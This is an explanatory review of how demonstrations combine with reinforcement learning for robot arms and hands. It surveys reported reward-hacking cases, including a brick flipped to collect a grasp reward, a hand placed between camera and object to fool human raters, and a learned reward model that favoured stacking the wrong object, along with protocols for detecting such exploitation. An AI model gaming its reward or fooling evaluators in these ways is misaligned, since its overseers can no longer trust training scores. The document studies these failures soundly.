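# Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning in robot control, and the reward failures that remain

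## Why robots are trained with both demonstrations and rewards

In robot learning, a robot's behaviour comes from data and practice instead of hand-written motion programs. There are two main methods. In imitation learning, people show the robot how to do a task, usually by steering it, and a neural network learns to reproduce what they did. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

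Many current systems use both demonstrations and rewards. Developers of generalist robot policies, which are large models that carry out many different tasks on instruction, train them on a vast collection of demonstrations. The resulting model is often not reliable enough to deploy, so developers use reinforcement learning to improve it (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*).

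The reward only approximates what people want, so a robot can sometimes earn it without doing the task. Demonstrations show the robot how the task is done. They may help prevent this failure, but their effect depends largely on how they are used in training.

### The parts of the problem

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm the task of placing one block on top of another, the easiest step towards building towers of six blocks.

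The state is the situation at a given moment, here mainly where the blocks are. An action is a single command to the arm. Here it consists of four numbers, three for the desired position of the gripper and one for the gap between its fingers. The arm receives 50 commands a second and has one second to place the block. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into an action.

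After each action the robot receives a reward, which is just a number. Nair and colleagues used a sparse reward, one that pays only when the task counts as done: 1 if every block lies within 5 centimetres of its target position, otherwise 0. The return is the total reward from some moment to the end of the attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor γ was 0.98 in these experiments, so a reward fifty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

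Most steps in stacking receive no reward, including essential ones such as closing the fingers around the block. To address this, a second network, the critic, estimates Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For each recorded step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state, and adjusts the critic to shrink the difference. Over many updates, the value of a finished stack spreads backwards to lifting the block, then to grasping it. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions with high estimated returns. In this scheme, the reward is the policy's only source of information about the purpose of the task.

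The algorithm draws its training batches from a replay buffer, which stores each recorded step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Off-policy methods can learn from steps that their own policy did not produce, and these may come from a human demonstrator (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

### Copying, and why it drifts

The simplest way to use demonstrations requires no reward. Nair and colleagues steered the simulated arm in virtual reality and kept 100 recordings of people building towers. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network on such recordings, adjusting it until its action in each recorded state is close to the person's, typically by minimising the squared difference. In *LeRobot*, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) point out that with this method nobody has to design a reward, the robot does less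 risky experimenting, and as few as 50 real-world recordings can be enough for one popular small model.

But the recordings cover only the states the demonstrator visited. Suppose the cloned policy lowers the gripper a centimetre to the left of where a person would have. That state is rare in the data, so the network's predictions are worse there and its next action is likely to be further off. Eventually the gripper closes beside the block and misses it, and none of the recordings include a recovery from that mistake.

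*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how errors compound when a policy imitates an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it performs a task of T steps on its own. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes per attempt, compared with an expected half a mistake if errors had no after-effects. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps, but the method requires an expert to be available throughout training.

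T²ε is a worst case, and how much errors compound in practice is less settled. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners have often found cloning effective, and that plain cloning solves the commonly used benchmarks well. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when commands are continuous, as they are for robots, the error of a smooth, deterministic learned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid this exponential growth, as can diffusion policies, which generate actions by random sampling, and cloning from sufficiently spread-out demonstrations. This may be part of why those designs are popular.

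Nair and colleagues' best cloned policy stacked one block on another in 65 per cent of attempts, but success fell to 1 per cent with a third block in the tower. Recent large models still fail, though less badly. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes cloned policies whose movements are broadly right but miss by millimetres at the end. Cloning has no particular means of correcting this, because its training objective gives a millimetre of error in open space the same weight as a millimetre at the moment of release, whereas a reward for success distinguishes between these errors.

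### Why reward alone struggles

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations did worse than cloning on this task. Its success rate was 0 per cent.

An untrained robot explores by moving more or less at random, and random motion almost never grasps a block, let alone stacks it. Every attempt gets zero reward, so the rewards don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Nair and colleagues had already used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the block ended up. But if the block never leaves the table, relabelling produces no examples of lifting. When they added demonstrations to the same kind of training, the success rate rose to 99 per cent.

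Demonstrations are not the only way to learn from sparse reward. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) lists earlier work that solved two-block stacking without them, by ordering the practice tasks automatically or by adding auxiliary goals, and its own method doesn't use them either. But these results show what is possible with a great deal of practice, which is hard to get on a real robot. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that such practice takes time, equipment, energy, and people to supervise and reset the scene, and that it sometimes damages objects. Nair and colleagues estimated that even with demonstrations, learning to lift a block to a target in the air would take about six hours of robot time. They considered their method impractical outside simulation for the harder tasks.

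The traditional answer to sparse reward is a shaping reward, which the robot receives for partial progress. For stacking, a designer might reward the arm for bringing its gripper near the block, then for raising the block, then for bringing it close to the target. Each added reward assumes something about what counts as progress, and that assumption can be wrong. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* when they trained an arm to push a plug into a socket. They first rewarded closeness to the goal, which lies at the bottom of the socket. The arm quickly learned to hold the plug against the outside of the socket, a short straight-line distance from the goal, and never explored the opening. In a Lego-stacking experiment, an arm flipped a brick over to get a reward meant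 for grasping it.

Vecerik and colleagues eventually built a shaping reward that worked, with separate terms for reaching the opening and entering it, but reported that the weights needed very careful tuning. With demonstrations in the replay buffer, a sparse reward did nearly as well as the shaping reward. By letting engineers leave out the shaping terms, demonstrations might prevent reward failures without constraining the robot's behaviour at all.

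### Reward exploitation and its neighbours

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning high reward without doing the intended task. Even a simple reward can be exploited. The sparse stacking reward above depends only on the positions of the blocks, so on the two-block task an arm would also earn it by holding the upper block in the right place and never letting go.

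Failed learning and imprecise imitation can also leave the blocks unstacked. An arm that has failed to learn earns little reward, and the training curve shows this. An arm that copies a demonstration imprecisely may knock the block away, even if its training used no reward. When an arm exploits its reward, the training curve looks like success, so someone has to notice the problem by watching the robot or by measuring something the reward leaves out.

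The plug pressed against the outside of the socket is a borderline case. Pressing it there earned more than anything else the arm had tried, but less than inserting it would have. The arm was stuck at a local optimum, and better exploration could have freed it. But when a reward ranks the wrong behaviour above the right one, better exploration only makes the robot more likely to find the wrong behaviour. Demonstrations are good at solving exploration problems, so they should help in cases like the plug. Whether they help when the ranking is wrong is harder to say, and depends on how strongly they keep the policy close to the demonstrated behaviour.

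### Four places for demonstrations

Demonstrations can enter reinforcement learning at four points:

- In the training data, engineers put the recorded steps into the replay buffer, so that the algorithm keeps learning from them alongside the robot's own attempts.
- In the actions, a behaviour-cloned base policy proposes each movement and a second network, the residual policy, adds a learned correction.
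- In the starting states, some practice attempts begin partway through a demonstration, for instance with the block already in the gripper.
- In the reward, a model learned from the demonstrations supplies some or all of the score.

Any such tie between the policy and demonstrated behaviour is an anchor, and anchors differ in strength and in how long they last. Merely starting from a cloned policy can be a very weak anchor. When Nair and colleagues cloned first and then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning, inaccurate estimates from the untrained critic ruined the cloned network almost immediately, and the result was no better than cloning alone.

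### The proposal to be tested

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, suggests that demonstrations could guard against faulty rewards. They had trained an agent on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, so the reward ranked the wrong behaviour first.

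The first possible remedy they listed was learning from demonstrations. They reasoned that nearly all humans would try to finish the race, so an algorithm that imitated humans would too. They also suggested human feedback on the agent's behaviour and transferring a "common sense" reward from similar games, but warned that these methods might have shortcomings of their own. The post doesn't report testing any of them.

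The argument holds when imitation replaces a specified reward, but robot developers mostly keep the reward because they need the robot to become more reliable than its cloned policy, and often faster than its demonstrators. A reward that can move the policy away from clumsy demonstrations can, in principle, also move it towards behaviour that scores well without completing the task, as in the lagoon example. The proposal therefore has to be tested again for each way of combining demonstrations with rewards.

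### What different evidence can show

Case reports show that a failure can happen, and often how, but they are weak evidence of how frequent it is, since people write up striking failures and rarely write up uneventful training runs. Testing whether demonstrations made the difference requires a controlled experiment that holds the task and reward fixed and varies only the use of demonstrations. Simulation makes such experiments practical and gives the experimenter the true position of every object. Even so, the samples can be small. Nair and colleagues had five training runs per method for three-block towers and one for six-block towers. Cadene and colleagues add that minor differences in implementation can change results considerably, and that variation in hardware makes this worse.

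Training on physical robots shows whether a method works with real cameras, friction and wear, but usually on few tasks and with few runs. Tests of reward models, the learned models that score a robot's behaviour, can show that a model scores failures highly, but they cannot by themselves show that a robot in training would find those failures. Proofs can establish what must or cannot happen under stated assumptions, though the history of the T²ε bound shows that the worst case may be far from the usual one.

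Experiments on game-playing and language-model agents can help test whether any of this holds beyond robots. They can be much cheaper to repeat than robot experiments, but the agents often choose from a fixed list, such as moves or words. Conclusions may not carry over between the two settings, because Simchowitz and colleagues found that imitation errors that compound exponentially with continuous commands grow at most polynomially when the actions are discrete.

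## Reported cases of robots exploiting their reward

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. This work is the source of the brick-flipping arm mentioned earlier, now a standard example of reward exploitation. Popular accounts describe the reward slightly inaccurately, and the error affects what demonstrations could have done to prevent the exploit.

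### The Lego arm

Popov and colleagues modelled their simulated arm on a real one in their laboratory, with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. At each step, the policy received the joint angles and the exact positions of both bricks, and set the speed of each joint. The arm learned without demonstrations. A program judged success from the bricks' positions in the simulator.

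With a reward for stacking alone, the arm learned nothing. Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards for the earlier stages:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gripper close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.0 |

The arm collected these amounts at every step the condition held, so a quick stack could bring a return of more than 100. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reward for reaching helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still did not stack the bricks. The arm learned the whole task only when Popov and colleagues also added two terms that rose smoothly, one as the gripper approached the first brick and the other as the held brick approached the second. This took up to 10 million steps, which they estimated as less than ten hours of practice on 16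 robots. The stacking policies they eventually trained succeeded in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

Researchers designing reward terms for a brick-stacking robot arm ran into three unexpected failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasping term gave the same reward for any grip that lifted the brick, so it did not favour grips that allowed stacking.

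In another case, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. With 100 steps left and the values in the table, holding the brick in the air earns 25 points, while stacking it within ten steps and leaving it there earns at least 90. But an arm that has never completed a stack has no examples of the larger reward in its training data, only examples of lowering the brick and losing a quarter of a point per step. If these values applied, the arm was stuck at a local optimum, like the arm that held its plug against the outside of the socket. Popov and colleagues don't give the values used when the failure occurred, however, and with a smaller stacking reward, holding the brick could have earned more than stacking it.

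In the third failure, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

Popov and colleagues show the failures in a video but don't explain how they noticed them. The return could have been a clue, because at the published values an arm that collects only the grasping reward can earn at most about 38 per attempt, far less than reliable stacking earns. A shaping reward at least makes this kind of check possible, provided someone has worked out the return for full success.

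### What the flipped brick earned

Most people know the flip from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post that introduces a catalogue of about 60 cases from across AI. The arm received a fixed grasping reward once the chosen point on the red brick was high enough. The post describes this as a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, which sounds as though a higher face earned more. In their table of rewards, Popov and colleagues justify the height test on the grounds that passing it is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That assumption fails if the program measures the bottom face, because turning the brick upside down puts that face on top.

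Because the grasping reward was fixed, the arm could earn all of it by flipping the brick, without holding on to it. If the reward had grown with height, the arm would have earned more reward by lifting the brick as high as it could.

The fault in this case was in a shaping term, although Krakovna and colleagues also use the case to illustrate how hard it is to specify the final outcome of a task. The reward for stacking was still in place, and at the published values it was four times as large per step as the reward for the flipped brick. Engineers who have demonstrations can often drop the shaping terms, as Vecerik and colleagues did with the plug, and this would remove a faulty grasping term. They would still need a test of final success, so a fault in that test would remain.

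### Starting partway through the task

Popov and colleagues then showed that the arm could learn without shaping if some attempts started partway through the task. They first tried a simple version, in which some attempts began with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. This improved learning with every shaped reward, but the arm still learned nothing with the stacking reward alone.

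They then started attempts from states all along the route to a finished stack. A controller that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps, from one up to the number it normally needed to finish, and the learning arm took over from there. Some attempts therefore began with the brick almost in place, where random movements have a fair chance of completing the stack. Once the critic has learned that those states are valuable, an attempt that begins slightly earlier only has to reach one of them, so learning can gradually extend back to attempts that begin with the brick on the table.

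With this change, a bare reward of 1 for stacked bricks was enough. Every training run learned to stack reliably within 1 million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots, compared with up to 10 million steps with the full shaping reward. The comparison is not exact, because Popov and colleagues also shortened the practice attempts from 150 steps to 50, and the million steps presumably exclude the controller's own training. The starting states came from that controller, but Popov and colleagues point out that a human demonstrator could supply them instead, as happened in later work.

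Demonstrated starting states constrain the policy only very loosely, since it never copies an action and is not penalised for unfamiliar behaviour. They help because they remove the need for the reaching and grasping rewards, on which all three failures depended. They would not protect against a faulty test for "stacked", and might even help the arm find the fault sooner, because more of its practice would take place close to the goal.

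### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case in which people judged the robot's behavior, rather than a program as with the Lego arm. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

DeepMind's catalogue credits this case to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). That paper presents the training method but describes no grasping task, and the first-hand account is OpenAI's post. The method uses no demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't necessarily demonstrate.

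In their experiments, a person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It assigns a reward to every step, adds up the rewards within each clip to get totals R₁ and R₂, and turns the totals into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the first clip's total reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and people keep comparing new clips of the robot's current behaviour.

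New comparisons collected during training correct some errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. A person who sees such a rally during training can rate it lower.

The grasping robot was a different problem, because people were rewarding what looked like a grasp. A hand in front of an object looks more like a grasp than a hand fumbling beside it. The reward model could therefore predict people's choices accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour, and more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the error. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The researchers don't report who noticed the problem, or how.

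Demonstrations of real grasps might have given this robot a better start, but they wouldn't have made the judgments of its grasps more accurate. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same from the camera's position, they earn about the same reward, and the fake is easier to perform. Whether the robot kept grasping would have depended on how strongly the rest of the training kept its behavior close to the demonstrations. Reward models that score camera images can be fooled in the same way, even when no person is judging.

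### Driving backwards without a reverse gear

Both of those robots were simulated, but an early case involved a physical one. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on board a small Lego robot. Sarsa learns from the robot's own experience, not from demonstrations.

The robot had to follow a marked path, and an automatic rule rewarded it for staying on the path. Its only actions were forward, left and right, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of them. It therefore didn't have to follow the bends to keep collecting reward, as the lack of a reverse action had seemed to require. It learned to drive up and down the straight first section, where it was in little danger of leaving the path. Anyone watching the robot could have seen the fault, but it didn't show up in the reward.

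The obvious fix was to reward progress along the path, but the robot's sensors were too limited to determine its position, so the revised reward function included a reward for moving forward instead. Physical robots often have this problem because a reward can depend only on what sensors on the robot or in its surroundings can measure.

The robot earned at least as much reward by staying on the straight as by following the bends, and with less risk, so better exploration would not have solved the problem. A demonstration of the full route would have shown the robot what its designer wanted, but following that route would still have earned it no more reward.

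### Stacking the wrong object

A case from October 2026 is closer to current practice because the robots follow instructions and a large learned model scores them. In *CriticHack* (2026), that model was Robometer, which judges images of the robot at work. Robometer rewarded robots for moving an object the instruction hadn't named. In one arrangement of a stacking task, training on this reward made the robot stack the wrong object more often.

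Training began from an existing policy that already chose the wrong object in some attempts. Reinforcement learning amplified this mistake, so the robot could exploit the reward without discovering a new behaviour. Someone who saw only the end of such an attempt, without knowing the instruction, might think it had succeeded. Policies that can follow instructions usually learn their first skills from demonstrations. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations, but it suggests that starting from a competent policy offers little protection when the reward favours one of that policy's errors.

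The researchers found the fault because they were looking for it. They worked in simulation, where they could check which object had moved. They tested their explanation by repairing the reward. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, produced new images and had the same Robometer score them. If the robot had stacked the wrong object, the new images showed that object back where it started, so moving it earned no reward.

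In three training runs with the repaired reward, the robot finished with no wrong-object stacks, and success on the task rose from 19 per cent to 82 per cent. On a second task, opening drawers, wrong-object failures fell by 8.3 percentage points (±3.7) compared with training on the original reward. On a physical robot, the repair reduced wrong-object failures by 13.3 points (±10.0), but the researchers tested only three policies and the success rate didn't change. The evidence that the reward caused the failures is therefore strong in simulation and weaker on the real robot.

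A simpler repair would be to withhold the reward whenever an unnamed object moves. *CriticHack* reports that this failed on the drawer task because a robot that opened the right drawer often nudged the others too, and so lost its reward. The repair that worked requires putting objects back and taking the picture again, which is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would need another way to do it.

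### Failure rates and unpublished cases

The reports of the three older cases don't include failure rates, so readers can't tell whether the failure happened in every training run or only once. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each version of their experiment, but they don't report how many flipped the brick or how many other versions of the reward they tried. OpenAI describes only one grasping robot.

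Collecting more cases doesn't show how common each kind of failure is, because the selection is far from random. The master list behind DeepMind's catalogue, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merged several existing lists and invited readers to send in any "interesting" examples that were missing. This is a good way to find out what kinds of failure are possible, but a robot that flips a brick is more likely to be included than one that grips a part slightly too loosely to pass inspection, even if the loose grip is much more common.

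Many cases are never published. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers mostly share such stories informally and seldom record them. It gathers 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from several areas of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. The collection is more reliable than most because many of the accounts come directly from the scientists involved, but the cases were still selected for being surprising.

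Companies and laboratories may have other reasons not to publish a failure, especially one in their own reward model. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the models and programs ("checkers") that judge robots' work, the evidence that a reward model resists exploitation comes from the people who built it, and the field has no shared benchmark for comparing these claims. The survey also points out that training a policy against a checker changes the behaviour it will later have to judge. A low error rate measured before training may therefore not last.

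These gaps make it hard to learn much about demonstrations from the published cases. The Lego arm, the grasping robot and the Mindstorms robot all learned without them, so their failures can't show whether demonstrations would have helped. Even if the catalogues turned out to contain very few robots trained with demonstrations, there would be several possible explanations. Demonstrations might prevent exploitation, or fewer people may have been combining them with reinforcement learning when most of these stories were collected. Robots trained to stay close to human behaviour may also exploit their reward in ways that people notice less often, such as neatly stacking the wrong object.

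Measuring how often robots exploit their reward would require checks throughout training. *No Free Checker* proposes a protocol that engineers could use without waiting for a shared benchmark. At each saved stage of training, they would run several checkers on the robot's behaviour. They would also set aside attempts with known outcomes that were not used to build the checker under test. If the training score kept rising while the other checks showed no improvement, the policy would probably be exploiting its reward. Using the protocol on training runs with and without demonstrations would give the comparison that the case reports lack.

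## Experiments that keep demonstrations in the training data

Many controlled experiments test demonstration replay, which keeps the recordings in the data the learning algorithm trains on. Replay helps robots find rewards they would otherwise miss. There is much less evidence on how it affects learning when the reward is faulty, because nearly all the experiments used rewards that worked.

### How replay works

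Engineers store demonstrated steps in the same format as the robot's own. The program that scores the robot also assigns the reward for each demonstrated step, so a step that pushes a plug fully into its socket is stored with the reward for insertion. At every update, the algorithm draws a batch of steps from both the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, and uses the batch twice.

It first trains the critic, moving each estimate Q(s,a) towards its target,

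target = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the current policy would take there. Suppose the last step of a demonstration earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The critic learns to value that step at 1, and the value then spreads back along the recording. With γ = 0.98, a step ten places earlier can reach about 0.82. All this can begin before the robot has earned any reward itself.

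The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that, for each state in the batch, the policy's own action gets a higher estimate from the critic. This calculation does not use the demonstrator's action, and neither the policy update nor the critic update depends on who performed the recorded step. Replay therefore provides information about the reward that demonstrated behaviour earns, but it doesn't train the policy to imitate that behaviour.

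### Learning from a single demonstration

Vecerik and colleagues named their method DDPGfD, after the learning algorithm DDPG and "from demonstrations". It loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer before training and never deletes them. It has no fixed share for them in each batch. Instead, every stored step has a priority:

p = δ² + λ|∇ₐQ|² + ε + ε_D

Here δ is the gap between the critic's last estimate for that step and its target, and the second term is large where a small change in the action would change the estimate a lot. The constant ε gives every step some chance of being drawn, and only demonstrated steps receive the bonus ε_D. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to p raised to the power 0.3. Demonstrations are therefore drawn more often while the critic's estimates for them are still poor.

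The four simulated tasks were inserting a peg into a hole, a hard drive into a computer case, a flexible two-pronged clip into its housing, and the end of a cable into a socket. For each task, a person recorded demonstrations by guiding a real arm by hand while the simulated arm copied it. Recording 100 demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. Across 64 trials per method, DDPGfD outperformed DDPG without demonstrations on every task, even when DDPG had the carefully tuned shaping reward. DDPGfD could learn the clip task from a single demonstration in which only one step had a reward.

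The trained policies usually finished in a quarter to half of the steps the demonstrators needed. The method did not force the policies to stay close to the demonstrations, which was an advantage when the reward was sound.

DDPGfD also learned to insert a nylon clip with a physical arm, although Vecerik and colleagues show only two runs. The reward program calculated the prongs' positions from the arm's joint angles, so it presumably could not have distinguished a prong that entered the housing from one that bent aside. Vecerik and colleagues report no such failure.

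### Adding a cloning loss and a filter

Nair and colleagues kept their 100 demonstrations in a second buffer. They drew 128 demonstrated steps for every 1,024 of the robot's own, about 11 per cent of each batch. They also added a cloning loss, a penalty on the policy for differing from the demonstrator in the demonstrated states:

L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖²

Here a is the demonstrator's action in state s. Training now balances a high estimate from the critic against a small distance from the demonstrator's action. Unlike replay, this pulls the policy towards demonstrated behaviour.

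It also limits how far the policy can improve on clumsy demonstrations, so Nair and colleagues added the Q-filter. The filter keeps the penalty for a demonstrated step only if

Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

The policy copies the demonstrator only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the policy's own. As the policy improves, this filter removes more of the penalty for deviating from the demonstrations.

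The method was tested on three simpler tasks before stacking. It learned to push a block to a target about four times as fast as hindsight experience replay without demonstrations, and to slide a puck to a target about twice as fast. It also learned to lift a block to a target in the air, which the baseline never did. It learned sliding even though only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The target lay beyond the arm's reach, so the demonstrator had to hit the puck with the right force. Relabelling made the other 93 demonstrations useful by treating the place where the puck stopped as the target.

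### Separating replay, cloning and resets

For tall towers, Nair and colleagues also reset the simulation to demonstrated states. They picked a random moment from a random demonstration, placed the arm and blocks as they were at that moment, and let the policy continue. As with the Lego arm, this gives the robot practice close to the goal.

Resets improved results on the hardest tasks but worsened them on some easier ones. The table gives the median of each run's best success rate. The sparse reward is given only for a complete tower, while the step reward rises by 1 for each block in place.

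| Tower | Reward | Without resets | With resets | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | sparse | 99% | 89% | 5 |
| 4 blocks | sparse | 1% | 54% | 2 |
| 4 blocks | step | 91% | 73% | 2 |
| 5 blocks | step | 49% | 50% | 2 |
| 6 blocks | step | 4% | 32% | 1 |

Nair and colleagues suggest that resets hurt performance because they fill the training data with late stages of the task and make the critic's estimates unrealistically high. Each method had only one or two runs on the taller towers, so only the largest differences between methods are informative.

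Removing the cloning loss while keeping replay had a clearer effect. Learning took about twice as long with three blocks, and the robot never succeeded on the longer tasks. With four blocks and the step reward, it added one block to the tower and then stopped.

Nair and colleagues subtract 1 from the count of blocks in position because the first block starts there, so a robot that stops after placing one more receives a reward of 1 per step. A complete tower gives 3. The replayed demonstrations included those higher rewards, but reaching for another block risked knocking over the ones already in place. Without the cloning loss, the policy settled for the smaller, safer reward. With it, the policy continued through the risky stage and learned the higher value of the full tower.

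This is the closest these experiments come to a reward failure, and replay alone did not prevent it. But the full tower earned the most reward, so the robot was stuck at a local optimum, like the arm that held its plug against the socket. The result supports using a cloning loss against that kind of failure, but it does not show what the loss would do if stopping early earned more than finishing.

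### A cloning term that fades on schedule

A different way of weakening the anchor appears in the work of Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail, using 25 demonstrations per task. Their algorithm, DAPG, has no replay buffer and learns only from attempts by the current policy. The demonstrations enter through the policy update instead. DAPG first clones them, then continues with reinforcement learning while an extra term makes the demonstrated actions more likely. The weight of that term is

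w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × A

where k counts the rounds of training and A is the largest advantage in the current data. The advantage of an action is how much more return it brings than the policy's average action in the same state. After 50 rounds, the factor 0.95ᵏ has fallen to about 0.08. The pull towards the demonstrations thus fades in every state at once, whether or not the critic agrees with the demonstrator there.

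With a sparse reward, DAPG reached 90 per cent success at moving the ball after the equivalent of 5.8 hours of robot time. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations took 98 hours and needed a shaping reward. On hammering, the times were 6.1 and 50 hours. DAPG also did much better than DDPGfD on these tasks.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also noticed that the hands trained on a shaping reward succeeded but gripped the hammer awkwardly, used the wrist oddly to unlatch the door, and held a finger in a socially unacceptable position while picking up the ball. They coped badly when the ball's size or weight changed. The DAPG policies moved more like people and were more robust. Demonstrations may therefore transmit preferences that nobody wrote into the reward. But the DAPG policies also trained without the shaping terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. A follow-up,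 *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), applied DAPG to real hands and described the earlier simulated policies as outperforming the demonstrations while keeping their style.

### Half of every batch

Later work simplified replay and removed the cloning term. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, which draws half of each batch from earlier data and half from the robot's new attempts. RLPD does not clone the data first, penalise the policy for departing from it, or reset to recorded states. The earlier data can be demonstrations or much poorer attempts.

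The half-and-half rule was not enough without a change to the critic. The policy looks for actions with high estimates, but for actions missing from the data, the critic is guessing. Some guesses are far too high. The policy moves towards those actions, and the inflated estimates feed into the targets for earlier steps, so the error can grow without limit. RLPD adds layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic. The estimate then cannot exceed the size of the weights w in its last layer:

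|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

Ball and colleagues tested how much layer normalisation mattered with only 22 human demonstrations across three simulated hand tasks. RLPD beat earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three. The critic's runaway estimates resemble reward exploitation, since the policy optimises a number that doesn't reflect the task. Here, though, the error is in the critic's estimate of the reward, and layer normalisation can't correct an error in the reward itself.

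Ball and colleagues also compared separate sampling with loading the demonstrations into one shared buffer, where the robot's own steps gradually outnumber them. Separate sampling learned faster on a pen-turning task and gave steadier results on a door-opening task. The exact share of demonstrations in each training batch mattered little, though 50 per cent was the best compromise.

### Replay in current robot systems

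*SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on physical robots, adopted RLPD's half-and-half batches. Several recent systems keep a similar mixture but change which data go into the demonstration half or how long they stay there.

*Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes a robot policy that keeps learning from its users' corrections. Half of each batch comes from the current session, a quarter from earlier sessions and a quarter from demonstrations. The researchers found that how often the algorithm reuses data is a poor guide to how much that data influences the policy. In one example, the first session had about twice the last session's share of the updates, but which session the policy had seen last mattered more.

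Other systems phase out the old data. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) starts training with half old data and ends with none, because some of that data comes from a simulator whose physics doesn't match the robot's. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts the mixture according to how closely recorded attempts match the current policy. On simulated walking tasks with poor starting data, it raised the average score from 18.8 to 32.0. Under either rule, demonstrations can lose influence just as the policy moves away from them, when they would need more influence to keep it close to the demonstrated behavior.

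There is some evidence that keeping demonstrations preserves skills. *ACCRUE* (2026) is a method for training large robot models on one task after another. When it kept only 5 per cent of its demonstrations instead of all of them, its final accuracy score fell from 0.961 to 0.894 and its forgetting score rose from 0.037 to 0.113. These scores measure whether the robot can still do its tasks, not whether it still does them in the demonstrated way.

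Where developers want the policy to stay near the base policy, they tend to add a separate term for it. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, improved a large pretrained robot policy on four precise tasks, such as driving a screw and plugging in a network cable. They first filled the replay buffer with the pretrained policy's own attempts, then added new attempts and human corrections. They also trained a small second policy to minimise

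−Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

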